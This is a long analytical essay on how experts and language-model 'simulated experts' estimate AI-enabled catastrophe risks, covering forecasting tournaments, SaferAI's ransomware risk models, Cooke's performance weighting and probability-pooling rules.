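Experts and superforecasters sometimes disagree more than they did on epidemics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both groups forecast disasters up to 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. For an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills at least 800 million people, superforecasters estimated 0.01% and experts 0.35%, which is 35 times as high. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

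The epidemic study asked about a nearer date and a smaller, better-defined disaster, and described the AI model's abilities in terms of specific tests. These differences may have helped the groups agree. But the participants were different too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In MIT's Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about broad categories of risk without writing out scenarios. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, such as "weapons and cyberattacks" or "power centralization", experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. With no new efforts to reduce the risks, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 at least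 a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. With practical, affordable countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

Experts could reach these numbers in very different ways. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, or $2.5 trillion over five years, so AI would have to account for only 4% of it to reach $100 billion. An expert who counts accumulated losses might consider a catastrophe almost certain, whereas one who imagines a single attack that kills a million people might put the probability well under 1%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different paths to the threshold, and that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They also described countermeasures only briefly, so each expert had to imagine what governments and companies would do.

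A large panel doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 27.5%. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. With that many answers, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation (how far individual answers typically lie from the average) of between 18 and 40 percentage points. Because no answer can be below zero, a spread this large around an average of 21% means that many experts must have been well below the average and a minority far above it. The average would be 21% if, for example, four fifths of them had said 2% and the rest 97%.

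People with identical beliefs could therefore have produced both MIT's 21% and the epidemic study's lower figures, so the gap doesn't show that the MIT panel was more worried. The epidemic experts' median of 0.3% a year comes to 1.5% over five years, and their 1.5% a year comes to about 7%, for a disaster with a tenth as many deaths. But MIT's category also includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and purely financial losses, and its figures are averages, which a few high answers can raise considerably.

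The MIT experts also differed about priorities. When each expert named three main concerns from the list of 24 risks, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists. Random choice would have put each risk on 12.5% of lists. The experts agreed much more about who was vulnerable. Where the median rating for a group of people or organisations was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the study's test for consensus.

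### What discussion can settle

Misunderstandings are the easiest cause of disagreement to remove, if someone notices before the final estimates that experts are making different assumptions. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues confirmed the two misreadings only after the workshop, too late to correct them.

Discussion also helps when experts have different evidence. For example, a specialist who knows what LockBit charged its newcomers can tell the rest of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasters who saw one another's forecasts and learned the results of a randomised trial, run by Active Site in mid-2025, of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. Afterwards, their estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range, and most had revised their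 forecasts for 2028 slightly downwards.

Participants saw the trial results and each other's forecasts at the same time, so the narrower range could reflect better evidence, a wish to fit in, or both. Showing half the participants only the trial results would separate the two. Their closer agreement is evidence about the risk only to the extent that the trial results caused it.

Disagreement about what a benchmark shows is harder to settle, because the experts already have the same facts. Both groups in the malware pilot, for example, read the same task descriptions. An experiment could help more than further discussion. Researchers could ask moderately skilled people to carry out a realistic attack on a simulated company network, some with an AI model that solves the hard puzzles, some with one that solves only easy ones, and some with none. If participants with the stronger model did little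 better than the rest, group B would have been right about the puzzles. Murray and colleagues recommend such uplift studies, and combining tests with different weaknesses. But they point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers, or test an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

Experts who agree completely about a trial can still disagree about the other obstacles to causing an outbreak. The forecasters in the laboratory study thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. They evidently expected other obstacles to stop many of the people whom AI had helped in the laboratory.

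Experts also disagree because they choose different base rates. Righetti's two comparisons for how many STEM graduates would attempt a biological attack differ tenfold, so experts who prefer different ones will disagree by that much before considering AI. Discussion can reveal this difference, and sometimes one comparison is plainly worse, but often both are defensible. SaferAI's shared baseline hides the disagreement without resolving it. For risks without precedent, experts have no such comparisons to choose from. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about risks such as misaligned AI and power centralization than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

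Very small probabilities are hard to estimate because nobody gets enough feedback to learn the difference between 0.1% and 1% a year. Two experts who both mean "very unlikely" may therefore give figures a factor of ten apart. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, that is the difference between 100 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Discussion may lead a panel to agree on one round number, but not necessarily a more accurate one. Asking experts to compare the risk with rare events whose rate they know could help. Earthquakes of magnitude 9, for instance, have occurred about five times since 1900, or once every 25 years. An expert who thinks a human-caused epidemic is a tenth as likely is in effect estimating 0.4% a year, and colleagues can debate that comparison more easily than the percentage.

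## Language models as simulated experts

If SaferAI had used human experts for all nine of its cyber scenarios, each expert would have had to provide about 1,800 numbers per round, assuming the other eight models are about the same size as the ransomware one. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario with human experts costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. A government could easily pay for nine, but it would still have to find the experts, and most of the specialists SaferAI approached didn't take on even one scenario. SaferAI therefore used a language model to simulate the experts for the eight scenarios other than ransomware.

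### SaferAI's procedure

Murray and colleagues wrote five *personas* (descriptions of fictional security experts) and gave each to a separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later adapted these personas for *Scalable Delphi*. Their versions are a defender with ten years in a security operations centre, a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

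Along with the persona, the model receives the baseline values for the factor it has to estimate. It first breaks the benchmark task into the steps needed to solve it and rates their difficulty. It then works through the relevant levels of AI capability, makes a first estimate, considers what its confidence interval would imply, and gives a final estimate. In early experiments, pooling the personas' answers and running a second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so Murray and colleagues used only one round.

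One cybersecurity specialist then checked all the values for plausibility. A reviewer can catch an absurd ransom estimate, but a hundred estimates that are each somewhat too low may all look reasonable.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the AI model whose Cybench score defined the "best AI of October 2025" in the risk models. For that level, it was in effect estimating how useful a system like itself would be to criminals. There is no evidence that this biased the answers, but using a different company's model as well would have been an easy precaution.

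### How it compared with the human panel

Murray and colleagues ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario for small firms, which nine people had already estimated, and compared the results. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Even if all six probabilities in the chain were 6% lower, the overall chance of success would be only about 31% lower. It's hard to say how impressive this agreement is, since both panels started from the same baseline and probabilities have limited room to rise. It would help to compare the simulated panel with a simple rule, such as adding three percentage points to the baseline at each level of capability.

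The simulated panel matched the human panel much less closely on quantities, such as the number of gangs, where its estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack are each 54% lower, expected damage is about a tenth as large. In the full risk model, the uplift in total risk based on the human panel's estimates was in some cases more than ten times the uplift based on the simulated panel's.

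Part of that gap probably comes from the simulated panel's narrower spread of opinion. A few very high outcomes raise the human panel's mean, and a panel without such outliers will have a lower mean even if its typical member agrees with the typical human. The human panel's distribution also had a longer upper tail for more capable hypothetical AI, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The simulated panel showed no clear pattern, and its uncertainty was lowest for the AI of late 2025.

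For some factors, Claude also gave a lower estimate when the benchmark task was harder, although the prompt stated that the imagined AI could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have depended on how relevant a task looked to the attack step. Alternatively, Claude may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than the researchers did in their ranking.

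Murray and colleagues found in earlier experiments that simulated experts resemble the more conservative human ones, and warn that simulated results may systematically understate total risk. An analyst can't correct for this by multiplying the other eight models' results by ten, because the gap may differ for phishing or espionage. An analyst can compare the uplift for small and large firms only if the same kind of panel, human or simulated, estimated both, since switching panels can change the result tenfold.

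### Testing a panel when the right answers are unknown

Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report.) They ran panels of five personas on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Unlike SaferAI, they kept the second round, with another instance of the model as mediator. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus.

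The researchers can't check estimates of future crime, so they look for failures that would disqualify any estimator. One test of calibration uses the published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers hide one score, show the panel the others with descriptions of the systems, and ask for the missing one. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. On BountyBench, predicting the average for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the panels.

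The panels also used the information they received. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers removed the names and descriptions, and rose above 0.85 when they put them back. Memorised scores don't explain the high correlation, because when the models had to state Cybench scores without seeing any others, their average errors were 13 and 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the main test.

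These results show that the models can estimate a known AI system's score by comparing it with its competitors. One rationale put GPT-4o at around 30% because it was weaker than one system that scored 60% and stronger than another that scored 22.5%. An expert estimating how many ransomware gangs a future AI system will create has no comparable results to work from. The test is therefore much easier than the task it stands in for, and passing it is weak evidence that the models can estimate the factors on which SaferAI's two panels disagreed most.

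Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with human ones. In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two human groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5.0 points from group A's, so they report that the simulated panel was closer to a human panel than the two human panels were to each other. That is correct, but GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points from group B, and nobody knows which group was right. Opus was 12.8 points from group A and gave systematically higher estimates.

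For the ransomware study, both simulated panels followed the human medians well on probabilities but not on the number of gangs or their attempts. For AI that can solve the hardest task, the final medians, as multiples of the baseline, were:

| | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.0 | 2.7 | 17.5 |
| Attempts per gang | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Product of the two | 6 | 4 | 79 |

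Replacing GPT-5.1 with Opus, while keeping the same personas and questions, makes the implied number of attacks about 19 times higher. But the calibration test gives an analyst almost no reason to prefer either model. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability estimates, were 0.129 and 0.128 across all three benchmarks.

The errors don't have a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human panel in SaferAI's study, whereas Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave higher ones in this one. The prompts and the number of rounds also differed, so the model may not be the only cause. But the comparison makes it hard to defend a standard correction that assumes language models are conservative.

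Lorenz and Fritz found a similar pattern outside cybersecurity. They repeated a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the human median was 120 mm, while both models gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that, across the three human studies, simulated panels stay close to human medians near known baselines and diverge as the questions move further from them. AI risk models most need expert judgement for questions far from such baselines.

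### Five personas of one model

Averaging several opinions improves an estimate because individual errors partly cancel. If everyone makes the same error, averaging does nothing. For $n$ estimators who are equally accurate individually, and whose errors have correlation $\rho$ with each other, the average is as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimators. Suppose the correlation between five personas' errors is 0.8. The panel is then worth about 1.2 independent experts, and adding personas without limit would never raise this above 1.25. Human experts' errors are correlated too, since they read the same industry reports and attend the same conferences, but they at least have different careers behind them.

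Nobody can measure the correlation for the ransomware panel without knowing the true values, but Lorenz and Fritz measured how far the answers differ, which gives some indication. In the first round, different personas on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on different models was 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. When they replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas, the panel's average moved by only 2 to 3 points, so telling a model to act as a malware analyst evidently doesn't give it a malware analyst's experience.

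One question in the ransomware study shows an error shared across personas and models, which can be identified because the question's intended reading is known. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The researchers wanted experts to start from $550,000, since another part of the risk model accounts for victims who refuse. Four of the five personas on each model instead started from 30% of that amount, or $165,000, while the human panel used $550,000 throughout.

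Discussion made this worse for Opus. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, the only persona that had started from the right figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and pointed out that the others might be confusing two quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

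The written rationales would not have exposed the mistake in the Opus panel, because they mentioned only things like "modest increases". The 30% calculation appeared only in the *reasoning traces*, the working text a model produces before its answer. For the number of gangs, both models cited the same limits on growth, including police action and the capacity of ransomware operations, but their first-round averages were more than six times apart. Across the whole study, the kinds of argument in the rationales explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated uplift beyond what the panel and the question already explained. A convincing argument from a simulated expert is therefore little reason to trust the number that comes with it.

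Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that the final spread within a simulated panel is a poor guide to uncertainty, and recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models. SaferAI's eight simulated scenarios use only one base model, so users can't tell which results would hold with a different one.

### Is matching human experts enough?

Murray and colleagues argue that language models need to "merely match, not surpass" human forecasters to be useful, because the models are much faster and cheaper. They cite research by Halawi and others in which language models gave reasonable forecasts of real events, and they expect forecasting skill to improve as models do.

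The argument works well for questions whose answers become known. If human forecasters have a good record on such questions and a model matches it, the model can replace them there and save a lot of money. But nobody has checked the ransomware panel's estimates against events. A simulated panel that agreed with it perfectly would also reproduce its errors, including any caused by who volunteered. The comparison is also less informative where the humans disagree, because almost any answer within a wide range will match one of them.

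Lorenz and Fritz reply that the lack of known answers is inherent in the task and applies to human panels too. They present their tests as partial validation and agree that none can be conclusive. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects simulated experts but accepts human ones without question, but it doesn't make the two equivalent. A security specialist may have unpublished knowledge from investigating break-ins, and the estimates of nine specialists are partly independent.

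SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* says the approach needs more validation before anyone relies on it heavily. Murray and colleagues recommend trying more personas, other prompts and questions with known answers, and they suspect their personas were too similar. Given what Lorenz and Fritz found, adding base models from other companies would probably help more than adding personas. GPT-5.1 and Opus date from 2025. Newer models may estimate better, but they would still need testing on the quantities on which those two disagreed.

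SaferAI could also spread its human experts' answers across all nine scenarios. Each expert gave 50 sets of answers, all for the ransomware scenario. Five or six sets per scenario from each expert could show whether the simulated panel's estimates are too low in every scenario or only for ransomware. The experts might answer less carefully if they had to learn nine scenarios instead of one, but the simulated results for the other eight currently have no human panel to compare with.

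Simulated panels are already clearly useful for preparing human ones. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a model can answer the same question repeatedly, with one piece of evidence removed or changed each time, without remembering its earlier answers. This lets researchers find out which parts of a briefing affect the result and which sentences are ambiguous. An $11 trial run before the workshop would have revealed the problem with the ransom question, and SaferAI could have reworded it before nine specialists spent weeks on the study.

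## Weighting experts by how well calibrated they are

SaferAI's ransomware simulation draws on each of its nine experts with equal probability, so an expert whose intervals are far too narrow influences the result as much as one who judges uncertainty well. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to ask questions with known answers. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology built the method now called the *classical model* around such questions. Analysts have used it in more than 90 professional studies, on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and food poisoning.

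### From test questions to weights

The experts first answer around ten test questions from their own field. In one American study of food-borne illness, a question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016; the answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the true answer will fall in the lowest and highest bins 5% of the time each, and in the two middle bins 45% of the time each.

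The analyst counts how often the truth fell in each bin and calculates

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $s_k$ the share of true answers in bin $k$, and $p_k$ the share that should be there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. $T$ is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is the p-value of $T$, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three, because the share in the fourth bin follows from the others). High scores are good. With ten questions the best possible score is about 0.83, because the expected half an answer in each outer bin can't occur.

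Calibration alone doesn't make an expert useful. Someone who gives enormous ranges, so that five answers fall in each middle bin, still scores 0.55. The classical model therefore adds an *information score*, which rewards narrow intervals. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% on each side. The score is

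$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the fraction of that range covered by the expert's bin $k$ on question $i$. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23 on that question, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Each remaining expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying different values and keeping the one for which the panel's combined distribution, scored as if it were another expert, does best on the test questions.

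### How one expert can end up with all the weight

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions:

| | Answers in each bin | Truth inside the 90% interval | $T$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 times out of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Expert Y | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 times out of 10 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

For Expert X, the sum is $0.4 \ln 4 + 0.6 \ln 0.667 = 0.311$, and multiplying by 20 gives 6.2. X isn't well calibrated either, since X's 90% intervals missed the truth four times. But X's calibration score is almost 20,000 times Y's, and narrow intervals can't make up for that. Even if Y had the information score of 1.15 from the example above and X only 0.23, X's weight would be nearly 4,000 times Y's.

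In a panel of nine with one expert like X, eight like Y and equal information scores, X gets 99.96% of the weight even without a cut-off. If X thinks AI will bring the number of ransomware gangs to 250 and the other eight think 1,000, the panel's estimate will be about 250. The combined distribution will be almost exactly X's own, so it won't show that the other eight disagreed.

In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recalculated the calibration scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75% were below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. The optimised weights typically went to one or two experts per study. In a panel on political violence, all 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, yet one of them received 98% of the weight. The weights only rank experts against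 each other, so the expert with the most weight may still be poorly calibrated.

Small changes in the test can also change the winner. If one of X's four misses had landed in a middle bin, giving counts of 1, 4, 3 and 2, the score would have been 0.31. With one more miss (3, 2, 3, 2), it would have been 0.014. X's weight would be about 22 times larger in the first case than in the second, though each differs from the actual result by only one question. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recalculated its weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out.

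### Do performance weights work better than equal weights?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, scored both combinations on the test questions from 33 studies, and performance weights scored higher in all but one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to comparisons of this kind. They use the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, and they measure success as calibration times information, which is the formula that the weights are built to maximise.

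Holding some questions back can test the first objection. Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of each study's questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33 studies. Their average advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, so much of the original gain came from scoring the weights on the same questions used to calculate them. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weights scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would score higher in 42 or more of the 49 studies about once in five million tries.

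Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen held back one question at a time and found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight when the method is tested on that question. This is a good point. Their own test held back two questions out of ten, which should cause some of the same bias, so the bias can't explain why that test favoured performance weights.

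The second objection still applies to the larger test, and it matters for AI risk. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted combinations had a lower average calibration score than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54). They still scored better overall because they were more informative, with intervals roughly half as wide. Someone planning hospital capacity may prefer the narrower range. But in a risk model where a few very high outcomes contribute most of the expected damage, an interval that is too narrow at the top is a worse mistake than one that is too wide.

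For single best guesses, the advantage of weighting is fairly small. Cooke and colleagues compare three ways of getting one number from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians gives errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted one. The first ratio amounts to a 39% reduction in error, not the 65% they report. Most of that reduction comes from combining whole distributions instead of medians, which requires no test questions. Moving from equal to performance weights reduces the error by only a little more than a tenth, and they don't mention holding back any questions for this comparison.

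Cooke and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from testing whether differences in experts' calibration are only luck. If they were, randomly reassigning a panel's answers among its members would produce panels that look like the real one. The researchers shuffled the answers this way 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such cases. So some experts are better than others at judging their uncertainty, at least on questions of the same kind answered at the same time. Cooke and colleagues expect about a fifth of panels to have no real differences in calibration.

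Performance weights also help more when the panel includes a very well calibrated expert. On held-back questions, the performance-weighted combination scored 2.1 times as high as the equally weighted one when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high otherwise. Nobody knows whether the panel for an AI risk study would include such an expert.

The cut-off may do more harm than good. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts and scored their combined judgments with a standard rule unrelated to Cooke's formula. Performance weights did between 1% worse and 6% better than equal weights with the optimised cut-off, and 16% to 19% better without a cut-off, when more experts kept some influence. These results come from simulated experts, but an AI study that tried performance weights could easily calculate them with and without the cut-off.

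### When the test questions share a surprise

The chi-squared calculation assumes that the test questions are independent. Suppose eight of them each ask for the number of terrorist attacks in a different region in the same year, as in the political violence study. If attacks surge worldwide, an expert who didn't foresee the surge may be too low on all eight, and the formula would treat that one mistake as eight separate ones.

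Calleo estimates that the 21 questions in that study carried as much information as about 11 independent ones (between 8 and 15, depending on the assumptions). In his simulations of strongly related questions, as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 under the standard formula, when only 5% should. Adding more questions of the same type doesn't solve the problem, because if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

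A simple correction is to divide $T$ by the ratio of actual to effective questions. If the ten questions in the example above count as only five, X's score rises to 0.37 and Y's to 0.0035. X's advantage shrinks from a factor of almost 20,000 to about 110, and X's share of the weight in the panel of nine falls from 99.96% to 93%. Calleo's corrected scores describe the evidence about each expert more fairly, but they didn't produce better forecasts than the standard scores in his simulations. They also depend on an estimate of how closely the questions are related, which is hard to make from 20 questions.

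### What AI risk studies have done so far

None of the AI risk studies described so far weights its experts by how well calibrated they are, and no other study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have used Cooke's weights for AI risk. Murray and colleagues gave their experts "simple calibration exercises" as practice rather than to set weights, and they took a plain average of their simulated experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues selected people by credentials, requiring at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Credentials show that someone knows the subject, but about three quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies, who also had credentials, failed the calibration test.

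Lorenz and Fritz used the equal-weight version of Cooke's model to combine their simulated experts' estimates of sea-level rise. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the full weights to a panel of language models, but on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark rather than a question of risk. The panel got 85.9% right with five test questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty. Exam questions suit the method because they are plentiful and have undisputed answers.

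Studies of AI risk do select some people by performance when they include superforecasters. Colson and Cooke point out that the forecasting project that identified superforecasters effectively gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. But superforecasters earned their records on current events, and their accuracy there may not carry over to estimating how many criminals will use an AI model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the laboratory trial comes closest to performance weighting. The institute scored 77 participants on 12 questions about the trial, whose results they hadn't seen, and reported the views of the most accurate fifth separately. This group consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and included none of the 17 virologists. Its median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for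 all participants.

The best forecasters still disagreed widely. The middle half of all 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the top 15, it ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. The institute calls the choice of the top fifth as the cutoff arbitrary. All 12 questions concerned one trial, in which participants did worse than most forecasters expected. Someone who tends to give low numbers would therefore have done well on many of the questions. That tendency could explain part of the top group's lower estimate for an outbreak.

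### Choosing test questions for AI-enabled harm

Ideally, the test questions would require the same skill as the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) came close by testing its experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. An AI risk study would need cases where it is known how much AI helped attackers, and there are very few. Researchers could use three substitutes.

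*Benchmark forecasts* are the easiest to collect. A researcher could ask what share of BountyBench the best AI system will solve by a certain date, and have the answer within months. Good forecasts would show that an expert follows AI progress and knows how uncertain it is. But SaferAI tells experts what the AI can do and asks what criminals would achieve with it, so skill at predicting AI progress would hardly help. Errors on different benchmarks are also correlated, because an expert who underestimated one new model would probably be too low on several of them.

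When Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts estimated hidden benchmark scores, the ranges they considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. An analyst who knew this could be more suspicious of their other ranges. But weighting the models by benchmark accuracy would have given GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 equal weight, so it would not have helped resolve their nineteenfold disagreement about ransomware attacks.

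*Unpublished results of uplift trials* come closer to the real question because they measure AI's effect directly. A research team that agrees to withhold its results for a few weeks can supply several test questions, as the laboratory trial did. A good score would show that an expert can judge what AI adds for the kind of participants and tasks in the trial. It would be only weak evidence that the expert can judge how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. A fair test would have to draw on several trials, because ten questions about one trial may provide only as much information as three or four independent questions, but few such trials exist.

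Questions about *cyber incident statistics* test knowledge of criminals and their victims. An analyst could ask what share of small firms paid a ransom last quarter and check the answers against an incident-response company's unpublished figures. Such questions would suit experts who have to build a baseline. But the researchers gave SaferAI's panel the baseline, so the questions would test knowledge the panel didn't need. They might still show which experts habitually give intervals that are too narrow.

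Jackson and colleagues report differences between sources, so the answers used to score experts may be unreliable. If one source gives an average loss of $300,000 and another gives $600,000, an expert whose interval ends at $500,000 is right or wrong depending on which source the analyst chose. The analyst could test experts on AI itself by asking them to predict the FBI's next count of AI-related complaints, but their success would depend partly on guessing how many victims notice the AI.

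A mixture of all three types would at least limit the damage from a single shared surprise. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that extra questions measure experts better but take more of their time. For SaferAI's panel the extra time would be modest, as fifteen test questions with three values each require 45 numbers, compared with the 200 that each expert already gives per round. Finding good questions could take longer. Cooke and colleagues report that in the 2018 ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set of questions took more time than thinking them up.

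Even a good set of test questions in Cooke's format would not measure the skill that matters most for catastrophic risks, which is telling a yearly chance of 0.3% from one of 3%. The format measures whether an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth about nine times in ten, which is relevant to ransom sizes and numbers of gangs. If an expert gives 0.3% to each of ten unrelated events, the chance that none of them happens is 97% if she is right and still 74% if the true figure is 3%. An analyst would need at least a hundred such events to separate the two with any confidence, and no AI risk panel has answered that many test questions.

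## Combining the estimates into one figure

Weights determine how much each expert counts, but the analyst still has to choose a formula for combining the answers. She can average the probabilities, average the odds, or take the median. For a rare catastrophe, one of these formulas can easily give a figure seven times as high as another.

### The main rules, applied to two panels

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, or *linear pool*:

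$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given by expert $i$ and $w_i$ is that expert's weight. The weights add up to one, so each is $1/n$ if all $n$ experts are weighted equally.

The *geometric mean of odds* starts from the odds of an event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The analyst raises each expert's odds $o_i$ to the power of the expert's weight, multiplies the results, and converts back to a probability:

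$$o = \prod_{i=1}^{n} o_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

The logarithm of the pooled odds is then the weighted average of the experts' log odds, so statisticians also call this rule *logarithmic pooling*.

The median is the middle answer. With unequal weights, it is the answer at which the running total of weights, starting from the lowest answer, reaches one half. *Extremising* moves a pooled figure further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1.

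The table applies these rules, with equal weights, to the final answers on the hardest task in SaferAI's malware pilot and to an invented panel's answers about a rare catastrophe.

| Rule | Malware pilot: 70, 70, 75, 38, 38% | Rare catastrophe: 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 2.3% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 59% | 0.47% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 59% | 0.32% |
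| Median | 70% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised ($\gamma = 1.5$) | 63% | 0.02% |

In the malware pilot, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are almost equal, as they usually are when all the answers lie between about 10% and 90%. But both fall in the gap between the two groups' answers. The median is 70% only because three of the five answers came from group A. If one of the people who said 70% had said 38%, the median would have dropped to 38% and the mean to 52%. Murray and colleagues pooled the answers by taking means. Reporting about 72% for group A and 38% for group B, with their reasons, would tell readers more than any single figure.

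On the catastrophe panel, the expert who says 10% contributes 88% of the mean, which would be 0.35% without that expert. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as the step from 1% to 10%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is about 23,000 under the mean and 3,200 under the geometric mean of odds. Unequal weights don't remove the gap. If the expert at 10% gets half the weight and the others get an eighth each, the mean gives 5.2% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.2%.

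### What each rule assumes about the evidence

The mean of the experts' probabilities is the right answer when one expert has the right probability, the others have nothing to add, and the analyst can't tell which expert is right. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with this case. The same reasoning applies to two versions of a risk model that make incompatible assumptions, if each version is equally likely to be true.

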